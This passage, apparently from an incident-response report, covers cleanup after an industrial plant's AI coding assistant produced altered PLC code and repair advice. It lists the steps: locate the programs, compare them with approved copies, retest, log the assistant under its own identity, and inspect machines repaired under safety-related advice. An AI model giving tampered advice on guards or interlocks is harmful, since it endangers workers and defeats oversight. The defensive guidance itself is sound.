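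A plant with a coding assistant also has to find every program the assistant wrote in that period, compare what each PLC is running with the approved copy, and repeat the tests scan by scan. Finding the programs is much easier if the assistant has its own identity in the logs, as CISA and its partners recommend. Someone also has to inspect the machines that were already repaired using altered advice, starting with those where the advice concerned guards, interlocks or stored pressure.
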